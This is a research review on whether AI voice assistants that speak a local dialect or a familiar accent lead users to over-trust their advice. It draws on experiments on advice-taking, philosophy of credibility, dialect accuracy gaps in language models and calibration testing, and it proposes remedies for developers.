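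The adviser's record mattered only when people received feedback. Without it, they were about as willing to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times (the ten-point gap in the last row was not statistically significant). The fourth view depends on people getting feedback, which they often don't outside the laboratory. People tend to ask for advice because they don't know the answer, and the outcomes of medical, financial or career advice may come late or have several causes.

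People without feedback still resisted many of the false claims. During the second experiment's opening questions, when the adviser disagreed with them, the accurate adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the inaccurate one 53%. But they did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and on the final question they trusted it as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues think people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim without being confident enough to blame the adviser.

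Resistance to false claims also depended on how sure people were of their own answers. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimate that the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive among people who were 50% confident. Confidence is a poor safeguard, though, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

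Even clear feedback did not remove overreliance. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its answer on the fifth question. Learning from feedback can also make the next mistake more damaging. In the third experiment, two-thirds of the people who had seen the adviser get four answers right gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the adviser disagreed. Trusting an adviser with that record was reasonable, but they could not tell from the record that this answer was wrong.

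The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with participants on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and the humans persuaded 50%. People seem to start with a great deal of trust in an AI and lose it if they learn of mistakes. If so, a familiar voice could do little to raise reliance at the start and might mainly slow the loss of trust after a mistake. Nobody has tested this, and Jones and colleagues' participants received advice only as text.

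The experiments may exaggerate how easily people defer to the model. Participants earned nothing for being right, had all five conversations in one sitting, and talked to a model that was arguing for answers it had been given. People might think harder about a decision with real consequences, such as whether to take two medicines together.

### Whether speech hides mistakes

Besides competing with the evidence of mistakes, a voice could also make mistakes harder to notice. Listeners would then miss the evidence that is supposed to correct their first impression.

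Gaiser and Utz (2023) gave people search results that were either accurate or partly wrong, as text or through a smart speaker. People rated the spoken results as more credible. They also rated accurate results above inaccurate ones, but by a smaller margin when they heard the results.

One possible reason is that listeners can't go back over a doubtful sentence as readers can. That can't be the only reason, because speech also raised belief when people had the text in front of them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about health, careers, medicines, travel and cooking to a mock chatbot. Everyone could read the answers, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although the effect was weaker for medicines. The voice made no difference to how trustworthy they found the system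 overall, or to whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere. The researchers did not vary the answers' accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether speech made errors harder to detect.

Neither of these experiments compared accents, but an American follow-up to Gaiser and Utz did. In it, 199 students heard accurate and inaccurate answers in synthetic American and British voices. On a 100-point scale, they rated the accurate answers 12.0 points higher than the inaccurate ones with the American voices, and 8.1 points higher with the British voices. The students therefore judged accuracy better with the familiar accent than with the more prestigious one. This counts against the idea that familiar voices make people less critical, and it fits the view that people trust the speech they expect of an expert.

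The result may be a fluke, though, because only one of the students' eight ratings of the answers and voices showed this pattern. A difference between users also fits the fourth view. Students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated the British-accented answers as more accurate overall, while those who used assistants at least once a month rated the two accents alike. Perhaps the regular users had learned from experience that accent doesn't indicate accuracy, or perhaps people who take to voice assistants never cared much about accents.

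### Accent, accuracy and reliance in one experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both the familiarity of a dialect and the accuracy of the advice, and then measure separately how much of the correct advice and how much of the wrong advice people follow, though several do part of this.

| Study | Varied accent or dialect | Varied whether the adviser was right | Counted correct and wrong advice followed |
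|---|---|---|---|
| Basoah and colleagues | Yes, in writing | No | No |
| Torre and colleagues | Yes | No, varied generosity | No |
| Corriveau and colleagues | Yes, for children | Yes, in the past | No |
| American and British synthetic voices | Yes | Yes | No, ratings only |
| Jones and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's advice was right 75% of the time and researchers recorded whether people followed or overrode it. With the simplest interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice. With the richest interface, those figures rose to 77.4% and 64.6%. The richer interface made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at spotting its errors.

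On those figures, the share of decisions in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. This increase came from the AI being right three times out of four. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the richer interface would have lowered the share. An experimenter who reported only the rise from 61.8% to 66.9% could easily have concluded that the interface improved people's judgment.

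A dialect voice might work in the same way, or it might change how well people notice errors, and combining the existing studies cannot show which. Participants in the investment game saw the outcome of every round, but most people who ask an assistant about their medicines see no outcome they can interpret. The accent effect of 41p in £8 found in the game is therefore no guide to how large the effect would be without feedback.

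## When it is reasonable to trust someone who speaks like you

In most of the experiments so far, listeners could not judge the quality of the advice from the voice, because the researchers gave every voice the same words. Outside the laboratory, they often can. If the woman in Upper Austria asks at a bus stop whether the road over the pass is open, she has good reason to believe a man who answers in her own dialect over a tourist, because he probably lives nearby and knows more about the road. He may also want the same things for the valley as she does, and they may know people in common, which would discourage him from misleading her.

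### Accent as a sign of goodwill

Cohen (2012), in *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, asks how early humans could have cooperated with strangers without being exploited by cheats. People who take help and give none fare better than people who help everyone. Helpers would do better if they could recognise one another by a visible sign, which theorists call a tag. But a tag that brings benefits also attracts cheats, and anyone can copy a badge or dye their hair.

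An accent is harder to copy. Children acquire one without extra effort as they learn to talk, whereas adults usually need long contact with native speakers to sound like them. Cohen's argument requires only that faking an accent take more effort than it is worth. A stranger who plans to exploit a village and leave will not spend years there first. In a comment published with the article, the linguist Peter Trudgill adds that anybody can pick up a new word, but vowels and consonants occur in everything a person says.

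People have long used pronunciation to identify outsiders. In a biblical story, soldiers at the river Jordan killed fugitives who could not pronounce "shibboleth" correctly. *Shibboleth*, a paper on a computer model of mimicry, mentions a modern case in which Ukrainians identify Russian soldiers by their pronunciation.

Cohen also draws on simulations of how cooperation spreads. In one, by Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, each agent had an arbitrary tag and a rule for whether to help agents with the same tag and agents with a different one. Cheats could carry any tag, yet the rule of helping only those with the same tag spread to 77% of the population. The tags did not keep the cheats out by themselves, however. Agents dealt only with their neighbours, and their offspring stayed close by, so helpers mostly met other helpers.

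Dediu and Dingemanse (2012), in *More than Accent*, agree that accent makes a good tag but doubt that it played a special part in human evolution. They think people judged strangers by a changing mix of signs, such as posture, gait and tattoos. Quentin Atkinson, another commentator, observes that subtle differences in accent add little where neighbours speak different languages, as in Vanuatu, which has more than 100 languages in less than half the area of Belgium. Cohen replies that accent need not be the only honest tag, and cites reports that people across Papua New Guinea pay close attention to small differences in their neighbours' speech.

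Atkinson also suggests that people who share an accent are more likely to have acquaintances in common, which makes it easier to learn about someone's reputation and gives that person more reason to protect it. If that is true today, the woman at the bus stop has a reason to trust a local, whatever happened in prehistory. But it is mainly a reason to expect honesty, and an honest neighbour may still know nothing about cough syrup.

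### How often fake accents succeed

Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, tested whether accents are hard to fake. (Jonathan Goodman of Cambridge is not the Goodman who wrote the thesis on voice assistants.) Speakers of seven British and Irish accents recorded sentences in their own accent and imitated recordings of the others. The researchers kept the imitations they thought best. Nearly 1,000 listeners heard clips about two seconds long and judged whether each accent was genuine.

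Listeners were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the larger of the study's two phases, the researchers estimated that people who spoke one of the seven accents were right 65% to 76% of the time when judging clips of that accent, compared with 57% to 66% for everyone else. Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Native listeners were right 64% to 71% of the time, and other listeners did little better than chance.

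An accent is therefore a useful but imperfect check. If a native listener judges 70% of both genuine and fake clips correctly, she accepts three in ten fakes as genuine. However, these fakes were the best imitations, and the mimics had to copy only one short sentence, whereas someone faking an accent throughout a conversation has more chances to slip.

Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow were especially good at detecting fake versions of their own accents, while speakers of standard British English did no better than outsiders with theirs. Goodman and Foley suggest that local history has made people in those cities more alert to impostors. But native listeners heard only their own accent, while outsiders heard all seven, so the standard accent may instead have had better mimics.

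### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an accent should change a listener's trust in an adviser. In an invented example, a woman meets 200 possible advisers, 100 of whom are well informed and well meaning. Of these reliable advisers, 90 have the local accent, as do 10 of the other 100.

| Advisers | Local accent | Another accent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90 | 10 |
| Not reliable | 10 | 90 |

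Before an adviser speaks, the chance that he is reliable is 50%. Once she hears the local accent, it is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

or 90%. If she hears another accent, it falls to 10%. Whoever thinks the first change reasonable has to accept the second, since both come from the same table.

These figures probably greatly overstate how much an accent tells you about reliability. If 60% of reliable advisers and 40% of the others had the accent, hearing it would raise the chance that an adviser is reliable only from 50% to 60%. The figures also depend on the question. Someone with a local accent may be more likely to know about the mountain road, but is hardly more likely to know about blood-pressure tablets.

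The example also treats "reliable" as a single quality. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning she must have genuine information and intend to share it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a man knows whether the two medicines mix and, independently, an 80% chance that he would answer honestly. The chance of both is 48%. Even if his accent guaranteed his honesty, that chance would rise only to 60%, because he still might not know the answer.

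### Speakers who get too little credit or too much

A listener who goes by accent alone will ignore the table's ten reliable advisers with a different accent and believe its ten unreliable locals. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the first error a credibility deficit and the second a credibility excess. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) gives accent as an early example of how both arise. Accent can quietly raise or lower a speaker's credibility, sometimes enough to decide whether the hearer believes a claim, though it seldom makes a hearer reject an obvious truth or accept an absurdity.

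Fricker accepts that people have to judge strangers quickly and that a stereotype may be a proper guide if it is accurate. In her view, hearers have a duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's social identity leads a hearer to give them too little credibility. An innocent mistake about the speaker's expertise does not count. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, despite clear proof that he could not have inflicted the victim's injuries.

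By this standard, a listener who knew the figures in the table and stayed open to further evidence would do the ten outsiders no injustice, though they would still go unheard. Real listeners rarely know such figures. Soukup's students in Vienna had no data on how often dialect speakers are wrong, yet they judged the same speakers less educated when those speakers used dialect. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* lists accent first among the reasons speakers go unheard. The political harm it describes is that people whom police, juries or complaints panels do not believe cannot contest how others treat them.

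Fricker once counted credibility excess as an injustice too, but came to think that it usually is not, because too much credit does not insult a speaker and giving one person more credibility does not require giving another less. Years of excess may still harm the speaker, for example by making someone with a privileged upbringing and a distinctive accent too arrogant to learn from criticism.

Lackey (2018) disagrees in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*. In one example, male scientists rate their female colleagues' reliability correctly but overrate their own, so they never accept what the women tell them. The men wrong the women even though they give them the credibility the evidence supports. Something similar could happen with accents. When a local and an outsider contradict each other, the listener can believe only one, so giving the local undeserved credit denies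 the outsider a fair hearing, even if the listener has judged the outsider accurately.

Lackey also argues that some kinds of excess credibility are insulting in themselves, such as assuming that a black man must know a lot about drugs. A milder example would be consulting dialect speakers about the hay harvest but never about medicine. A developer who gave an assistant a Bavarian voice for farming questions and a standard German voice for health questions could reinforce that division, even if users liked the arrangement.

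These philosophers are mainly concerned with wrongs to speakers. When the speaker is a synthetic adviser, the listener is at greater risk. Believing the voice too readily wrongs nobody, but it could lead her to take two medicines that she should not combine.

### Trusting without trusting blindly

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. Pedestrians on a crowded street can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Similarly, a listener can believe most of what people tell her while watching for signs that something is wrong.

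Some psychologists think people accept whatever they hear and check it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people invented definitions of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false definitions as true. But the definitions had no bearing on their lives. Later researchers used claims with more obvious consequences, such as whether a man was a good father, and found no automatic acceptance. If consequences make people more alert, the woman should be more alert when she asks about her own tablets than she would be to trivia in an experiment.

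A listener can check the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or the content, by noticing when a claim conflicts with what she already believes. Judging a source separately for each topic and situation takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, and a familiar accent can easily be part of it. Checking the content takes less effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. If the assistant says the syrup is safe and the woman remembers a pharmacist's warning about it, she has to doubt one of them. But she won't notice a conflict if she knows nothing about the syrup.

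People can be vigilant about an adviser's claims without being vigilant about the adviser. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study doubted many of an inaccurate adviser's claims but did not come to doubt the adviser. Results like these suggest that vigilance is a poor safeguard against an adviser that is wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Sperber and colleagues proposed a research programme on vigilance but did not measure how well it works.

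### When anyone can choose the accent

The worked example depends on unreliable advisers seldom having the local accent, but a developer can give an assistant that accent without ever having been to Upper Austria. If 90% of reliable assistants and 90% of unreliable ones have the local accent, the sum becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

and hearing the accent tells the woman nothing. If only 30% of the unreliable ones had adopted it, the chance would be 75%, so the evidence weakens gradually as the accent gets easier to copy. It could even count against the assistant. If unreliable assistants used the accent twice as often as reliable ones, hearing it should lower the chance from 50% to 33%.

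Arne Traulsen and Julián García, who also commented on Cohen's article, write that in models that allow for mutation, "any tag will be eventually faked", and cooperation survives only if the cooperators can move quickly to a new tag. A community cannot change its accent fast enough to keep up with improvements in speech synthesis.

The other reasons for trusting a local also depend on a person being behind the voice. The man at the bus stop has to live among people who would hear about it if he lied. A software company also has a reputation to protect, but using a local accent does not make it answerable to anyone in the valley. If the regional health service ran the assistant, patients would have someone to complain to, whichever voice it used.

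A dialect can still be evidence of how developers made a system, since they may need help from people who speak the dialect to get its words and grammar right. Suppose local doctors have checked the answers of 20 out of 100 AI health assistants. Twelve of those 20 speak good Upper Austrian dialect, and so do 12 of the 80 unchecked ones. An assistant that speaks the dialect well then has a 50% chance of having been checked, compared with 20% for all the assistants. If general-purpose models learn the dialect and 48 of the unchecked assistants speak it equally well, the chance falls back to 20%.

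Mistakes in the dialect may be more informative than fluency. An assistant that gets common verbs wrong has probably not had much attention from local speakers, while one that gets them right may have had their help or may have learned from text on the internet. Even if local speakers did help, that is little evidence that the medical advice is sound if they were only correcting grammar. Someone asking about cough syrup needs to know whether a qualified person checked the answers about drug interactions, and a developer could tell users that in any dialect.

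The woman may also have a good reason, unrelated to evidence, to choose the dialect voice. If she finds it easier to follow, she is less likely to mishear a dose. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and she understands 90% of its answers in standard German and 99% in dialect. She then gets and understands a correct answer 72% of the time with the standard voice and about 79% with the dialect voice. The switch helps her, but the assistant is still wrong one time in five. Sperber and colleagues likewise distinguish understanding a message from accepting it. She can be surer of what the assistant said without being surer that it is true.

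New information should affect these reasons differently. If the woman learns that the developer picked the voice from a menu, she should stop treating the accent as a sign of a neighbour's knowledge or goodwill. If she learns that no local speaker worked on the system, she should also stop treating the dialect as a sign that anyone local checked it. Neither discovery makes the voice harder to understand, so she could reasonably keep using it while trusting its medical answers no more than she would if it spoke standard German.

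## How to keep trust calibrated when a model speaks the local dialect

Unlike the woman in Upper Austria, many people understand the standard variety poorly, and some cannot read. Localization, which means adapting a model's language, dialect, voice or content to a particular community, may be the only way to give them advice they can use. It can also reduce underreliance. A farmer may ignore a correct recommendation if he only half understands it or assumes it comes from people who have never seen his district.

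A model may speak a dialect well but answer less accurately in it. Its users would then get worse advice in a voice that makes them more willing to follow it.

### Field evidence for local-language assistants

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports what developers learned from running these services. WhatsApp suited younger farmers and those used to digital tools, but the services needed telephone lines to reach many women and older people. For minority languages, speech recognition and translation often worked too poorly to support a service. Even in Hindi, farming terms caused errors. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response* describes a COVID-19 chatbot in Malawi that worked only in Chichewa and English, which limited access for speakers of other languages.

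People use local-language assistants when they can get them. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, an Indian government voice chatbot has handled more than 8.2 million farmers' queries about subsidies and welfare payments in several languages. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) reports a small trial of a WhatsApp chatbot that turned readings from sensors in farmers' fields into local-language advice. The farmers largely stopped using a dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot almost daily for the 15 days it ran. Language may not have been why they used the chatbot more, since it also sent alerts and ran in an app they already had.

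*Cultivating the Future* is by Digital Green, the organisation behind the farm-advice app FarmerChat. It cites a 2025 study in which 70% of farmers applied the app's recommendations within 30 days and 73% were using digital advice for the first time. The 70% figure measures reliance, which is good only if the recommendations were right.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, one of two randomised trials that measured outcomes, tested a health chatbot that researchers and community members in China had designed together. Some of the 2,113 participants used its lessons before a medical consultation and the rest had only the consultation. Those who used the chatbot scored higher on an objective measure of health awareness (2.95 against 2.34, or about half a standard deviation). The comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came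 from the local design and how much from having any lessons at all.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The trial did not test language, but a trial of a dialect assistant should also measure patient outcomes.

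Larger trials of farm advice may provide more evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is the registration for a trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until 2028. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, in 240 Nigerian villages, is the most relevant to calibration because it will measure trust and satisfaction as well as yields. But every farmer in that trial can use the local language, so it cannot isolate the effect of the language. No published field trial appears to compare outcomes for the same assistant offered in a local and a standard variety.

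### When the user speaks dialect

Dialect can enter a conversation through the user's question or the model's answer. Most researchers have studied the question.

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, logic, maths and planning. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and further checks confirmed that they kept the original meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the standard versions and 71.6% of the dialect versions. About four-fifths of that gap came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Telling the model to reason step by step cut the overall gap to about four points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, solved 89.2% of the standard versions and 86.6%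 of the dialect versions.

Lin and colleagues found that having the model rephrase a dialect question in standard English before answering helped, but did not close the performance gap between dialect and standard English. They also added typing errors to the standard questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the dialect. The larger models still did worse on the dialect, so unfamiliar spelling cannot be the whole problem. In one case, GPT-4o mistook the instruction "you gon' write a python function" for a statement.

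Newer models have smaller gaps. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) ran a revised version of the test on eight models. All of them did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when it reasoned before answering, scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in dialect, so its share of wrong answers rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger drops in accuracy on questions that models had answered correctly in standard English. When the researchers put these questions into Singaporean or African American English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This method exaggerates the effect of dialect because a model will have guessed some of its correct answers and would lose some of those after any rewording.

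*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) also varied the user's side of the conversation, but used people's ordinary writing rather than a chosen dialect. The study added the same question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers that different groups received. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. A doctor had confirmed that the right medical answers did not depend on who was asking.

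One of the two models, Llama 3, answered Black and White users differently on just under half of the medical questions. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to most non-White groups than to White users with the same qualifications, although the largest average difference was only a little over $400. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor.

These results are about the consistency of the models' answers, not their accuracy. A model answered "differently" if the probability of a "yes" shifted by a statistically significant amount, which may be too small to change the answer most users would get. The researchers also picked the medical and legal questions that the models were least sure about, and some users may have mentioned their age or ethnicity outright. Still, if two people with the same symptoms should get the same answer, any systematic difference means the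 model is serving one group less well.

The woman in Upper Austria would face most of these problems whichever voice she chose, because they depend on how she talks to the assistant. A dialect voice could make them worse by encouraging her to reply in dialect instead of standard German.

### When the model speaks dialect

There is less evidence on the model's own speech. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) separates the language of a maths problem from the language the model reasons in. When both were English, Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 53.6% of medium-difficulty problems. Models did worse when they had to reason in another language, even if the problem stayed in English. The losses were greatest for languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu, and grew on harder problems.

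A model that reasons in standard German and translates only its conclusion into Bavarian may lose little accuracy. But the translation can introduce new mistakes, such as a missing "not" or a changed dose.

Training a model on dialect can also affect its general ability. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) trained three models further on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from 18 varieties of English. On a set of hard reasoning problems, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 70.0% to 55.9%, then rose to 73–74% after further training. Llama-3.1-8B's score at first fell only about a point from 46.5%, but two of the three methods used in the last stage of training left it at 30.7% and 34.1%. Those two methods also changed how the models wrote in ways that test scores did not reflect. A developer therefore can't tell from how local a model sounds whether it has become less accurate.

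*Answering in the User's Variety* reports more encouraging results. A small model trained to match its users' dialect solved 60.6% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 60.5% for a comparison model. However, the problems were in standard English, and the model had been trained to answer standard English in standard English. The result therefore shows that the model kept its ability in maths, but not that it was equally accurate when it answered in dialect.

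Models are still far from speaking many small dialects fluently. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) reports that models correctly defined an average of 4.2% of words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city, compared with 86.9% of English words. Local people would soon notice that such a model did not know their dialect. The risk of misplaced trust grows when a model learns to sound like a local before its answers become reliable.

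Telling a model which dialect it is reading can make its answers less accurate. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) reports that accuracy nearly always fell when researchers told models which Arabic dialect a question was in. The drop was usually one to three points, but it was 16 points for one model on Syrian questions. A developer who adds "the user speaks Bavarian" to a model's instructions should check that the answers don't get worse.

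### Confident wording in different languages

A less accurate model would do less harm if it sounded less certain. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether models sound less certain when they are less accurate in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models the same 7,494 knowledge questions in each language and asked for answers that included an expression of certainty, such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". Native or advanced speakers judged how strong the expressions were.

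Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual people trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer, and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look one up. The chance that a confident answer will mislead someone is roughly the share of confident answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of confident openings that people relied on. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident openings people relied on | Chance of being misled |
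|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column covers only confidently worded answers, which made up 53% of GPT-4o's answers in German and 42% in English. About 5.1% of all its German answers would therefore be confident, wrong and relied on (0.53 × 9.6%), compared with 3.1% of its English answers.

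The bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, even though GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, which should have made people more careful. Presumably, Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is only a weak sign of doubt. Dialects may differ in similar ways, but nobody appears to have measured whether a Bavarian "I think" sounds as doubtful as its standard German equivalent.

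The multiplication assumes that people treat confident answers to trivia and to the harder knowledge questions alike. It also leaves out answers that express no level of certainty, which models normally give unless someone asks for a hedge. Earlier research found that people relied on these answers even more than on confident ones.

### How much lower accuracy costs the listener

With the earlier invented figures for reliance, the woman's final accuracy is 0.3 + 0.6*p* with the neutral voice and 0.2 + 0.75*p* with the familiar one. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time in standard German but only 60% in dialect.

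| Voice | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 78% | 66% |
| Familiar | 80% | 65% |

Her accuracy falls by 13 percentage points when she moves from a neutral voice that is right 80% of the time to a familiar voice that is right 60% of the time. It would have fallen to 66% even if the less accurate assistant had kept the neutral voice, so 12 of the 13 points come from the assistant's lower accuracy and only one from her greater readiness to follow it. Better calibration can therefore recover little of the loss, and the developer has to improve the answers.

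A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. To match the neutral voice's 78%, the familiar voice needs

0.2 + 0.75*p* = 0.78

which gives *p* = 77.3%. In this example the dialect version can be up to 2.7 points less accurate before she is worse off. If the standard version is right 90% of the time, the allowance grows to 4.7 points, because when most advice is right she gains more by following it. Yang's gaps of 1.5 to 5.7 points are of about this size, although they come from the user's dialect rather than the model's. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap is either harmless or decisive without measuring it.

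### Testing a dialect version

Before releasing a dialect voice, a developer should measure how accurate the model is in that dialect, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how often people follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

The questions should come from the people who will use the assistant. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. For a dialect test, native speakers should write each question in both varieties. Software that follows grammatical rules is not a good substitute, because Lin and colleagues found that its rewritten questions lowered scores less than those rewritten by people.

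Bad translations can distort the result in the other direction. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that translation errors and scoring details can skew comparisons between languages. In its first results, models did surprisingly badly in French, sometimes worse than in Swahili or Telugu, although French has far more training data.

The test should vary the user's dialect and the model's separately. Each question is asked in both the standard language and the dialect, and the model answers each version in both. If accuracy falls only when the question is in dialect, the developer needs to improve how the model understands its users. If it falls only when the answer is in dialect, the problem is in how the model reasons or words its reply. For a voice assistant, the questions and answers should be spoken, so that the test includes errors in speech recognition.

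A few dozen questions are too few to compare a model's accuracy in two varieties reliably. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each variety, a difference between 90% and 87% accuracy is only about twice its standard error, which is barely detectable. Using the same questions in both varieties makes the comparison more precise, but rare and dangerous mistakes, such as missed drug interactions, need a larger test of their own.

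To check confidence, the developer can group answers by how sure the model says it is and compare each group's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

error = sum of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − stated confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in dialect, each with a stated confidence. The confidence is 90% for 60 of the answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It is 60% for the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The average calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points, and all of it comes from the answers given with 90% confidence.

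The developer should measure calibration separately for each dialect, because an average over all users can hide a problem in a small group. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that models were less accurate and worse calibrated in languages with less training data. If the assistant expresses confidence in words, the developer should first ask dialect speakers what percentage each phrase suggests to them.

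Measuring reliance requires an experiment with listeners. One group should hear the same mixture of right and wrong answers in both voices, which isolates the effect of the voice on *Rc* and *Rw*. Another group should use the real dialect and standard versions, mistakes included, so the developer can compare how often people end up with the right answer. A dialect voice could pass the first comparison and fail the second because the model behind it is less accurate. Some participants should use the assistant for several weeks, since first reactions to a dialect voice may fade.

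### Remedies

Providing sources is the measure with the best evidence, although that evidence comes from written answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, links made participants more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to check. Adding an explanation weakened the benefit of links. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers with links alone, but 76.9% of those with links and an explanation.

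The links in that experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. A voice assistant would have to send them to the user's phone, and the page about cough syrup would probably be in standard German. The link would help the woman in Upper Austria but not someone who uses a phone line because he cannot read.

Visible contradictions may also help people reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One such answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned which ones would, so those questions may have been easier. Listeners may also miss a contradiction that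 readers would catch.

A developer could ask the model each question in both dialect and standard German. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the assistant could tell the user so. This would miss mistakes that appear in both answers, and it still needs testing with users.

The words a model uses to express confidence should suit each dialect. Rathi and colleagues' Japanese results suggest that translating an English hedge is not enough, because listeners may discount the hedge. A developer could instead ask dialect speakers how certain various phrases sound, then choose phrases that match the model's measured accuracy in that dialect. This is a sensible extension of the research on languages, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

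Warnings about the voice itself look less promising. In the 2010 experiment, a warning removed the bias against mild accents but not heavy ones, and that bias made people believe speakers too little, not too much. A general warning may also make people reject correct advice along with wrong advice. In the example above, even a warning that cancelled the familiar voice's whole effect would raise final accuracy only from 65% to 66%. It would be more useful to tell the woman that the assistant makes more mistakes about medicines in dialect and that she should ask a pharmacist before combining two medicines.

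Letting users choose the voice is a good policy for other reasons. Some people object to an imitation of their dialect, and a model cannot reliably guess which dialect a user speaks. *DialectLLM* reports that even strong models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify users' dialects. The model also has to follow the user's choice. The small model in *Answering in the User's Variety* still used some dialect features after users had asked for standard English.

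People can choose the voice they like best without learning how accurate it is, so offering a choice does not calibrate trust. The menu where they choose a voice could help by showing how often each version was right in tests on health, farming or benefits. If the dialect version scored 85% on medicines and the standard one 95%, a user could ask about the weather in dialect and switch to the standard version to ask about cough syrup.

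A developer could also make that switch for her and use standard speech for all high-stakes answers. One objection is that this treats dialects as unfit for serious matters. The switch would also be hardest on people who understand standard speech poorly, just when a misunderstanding could hurt them most. If people already trust standard speech because it sounds expert, it could also make them more likely to follow dangerously wrong advice.

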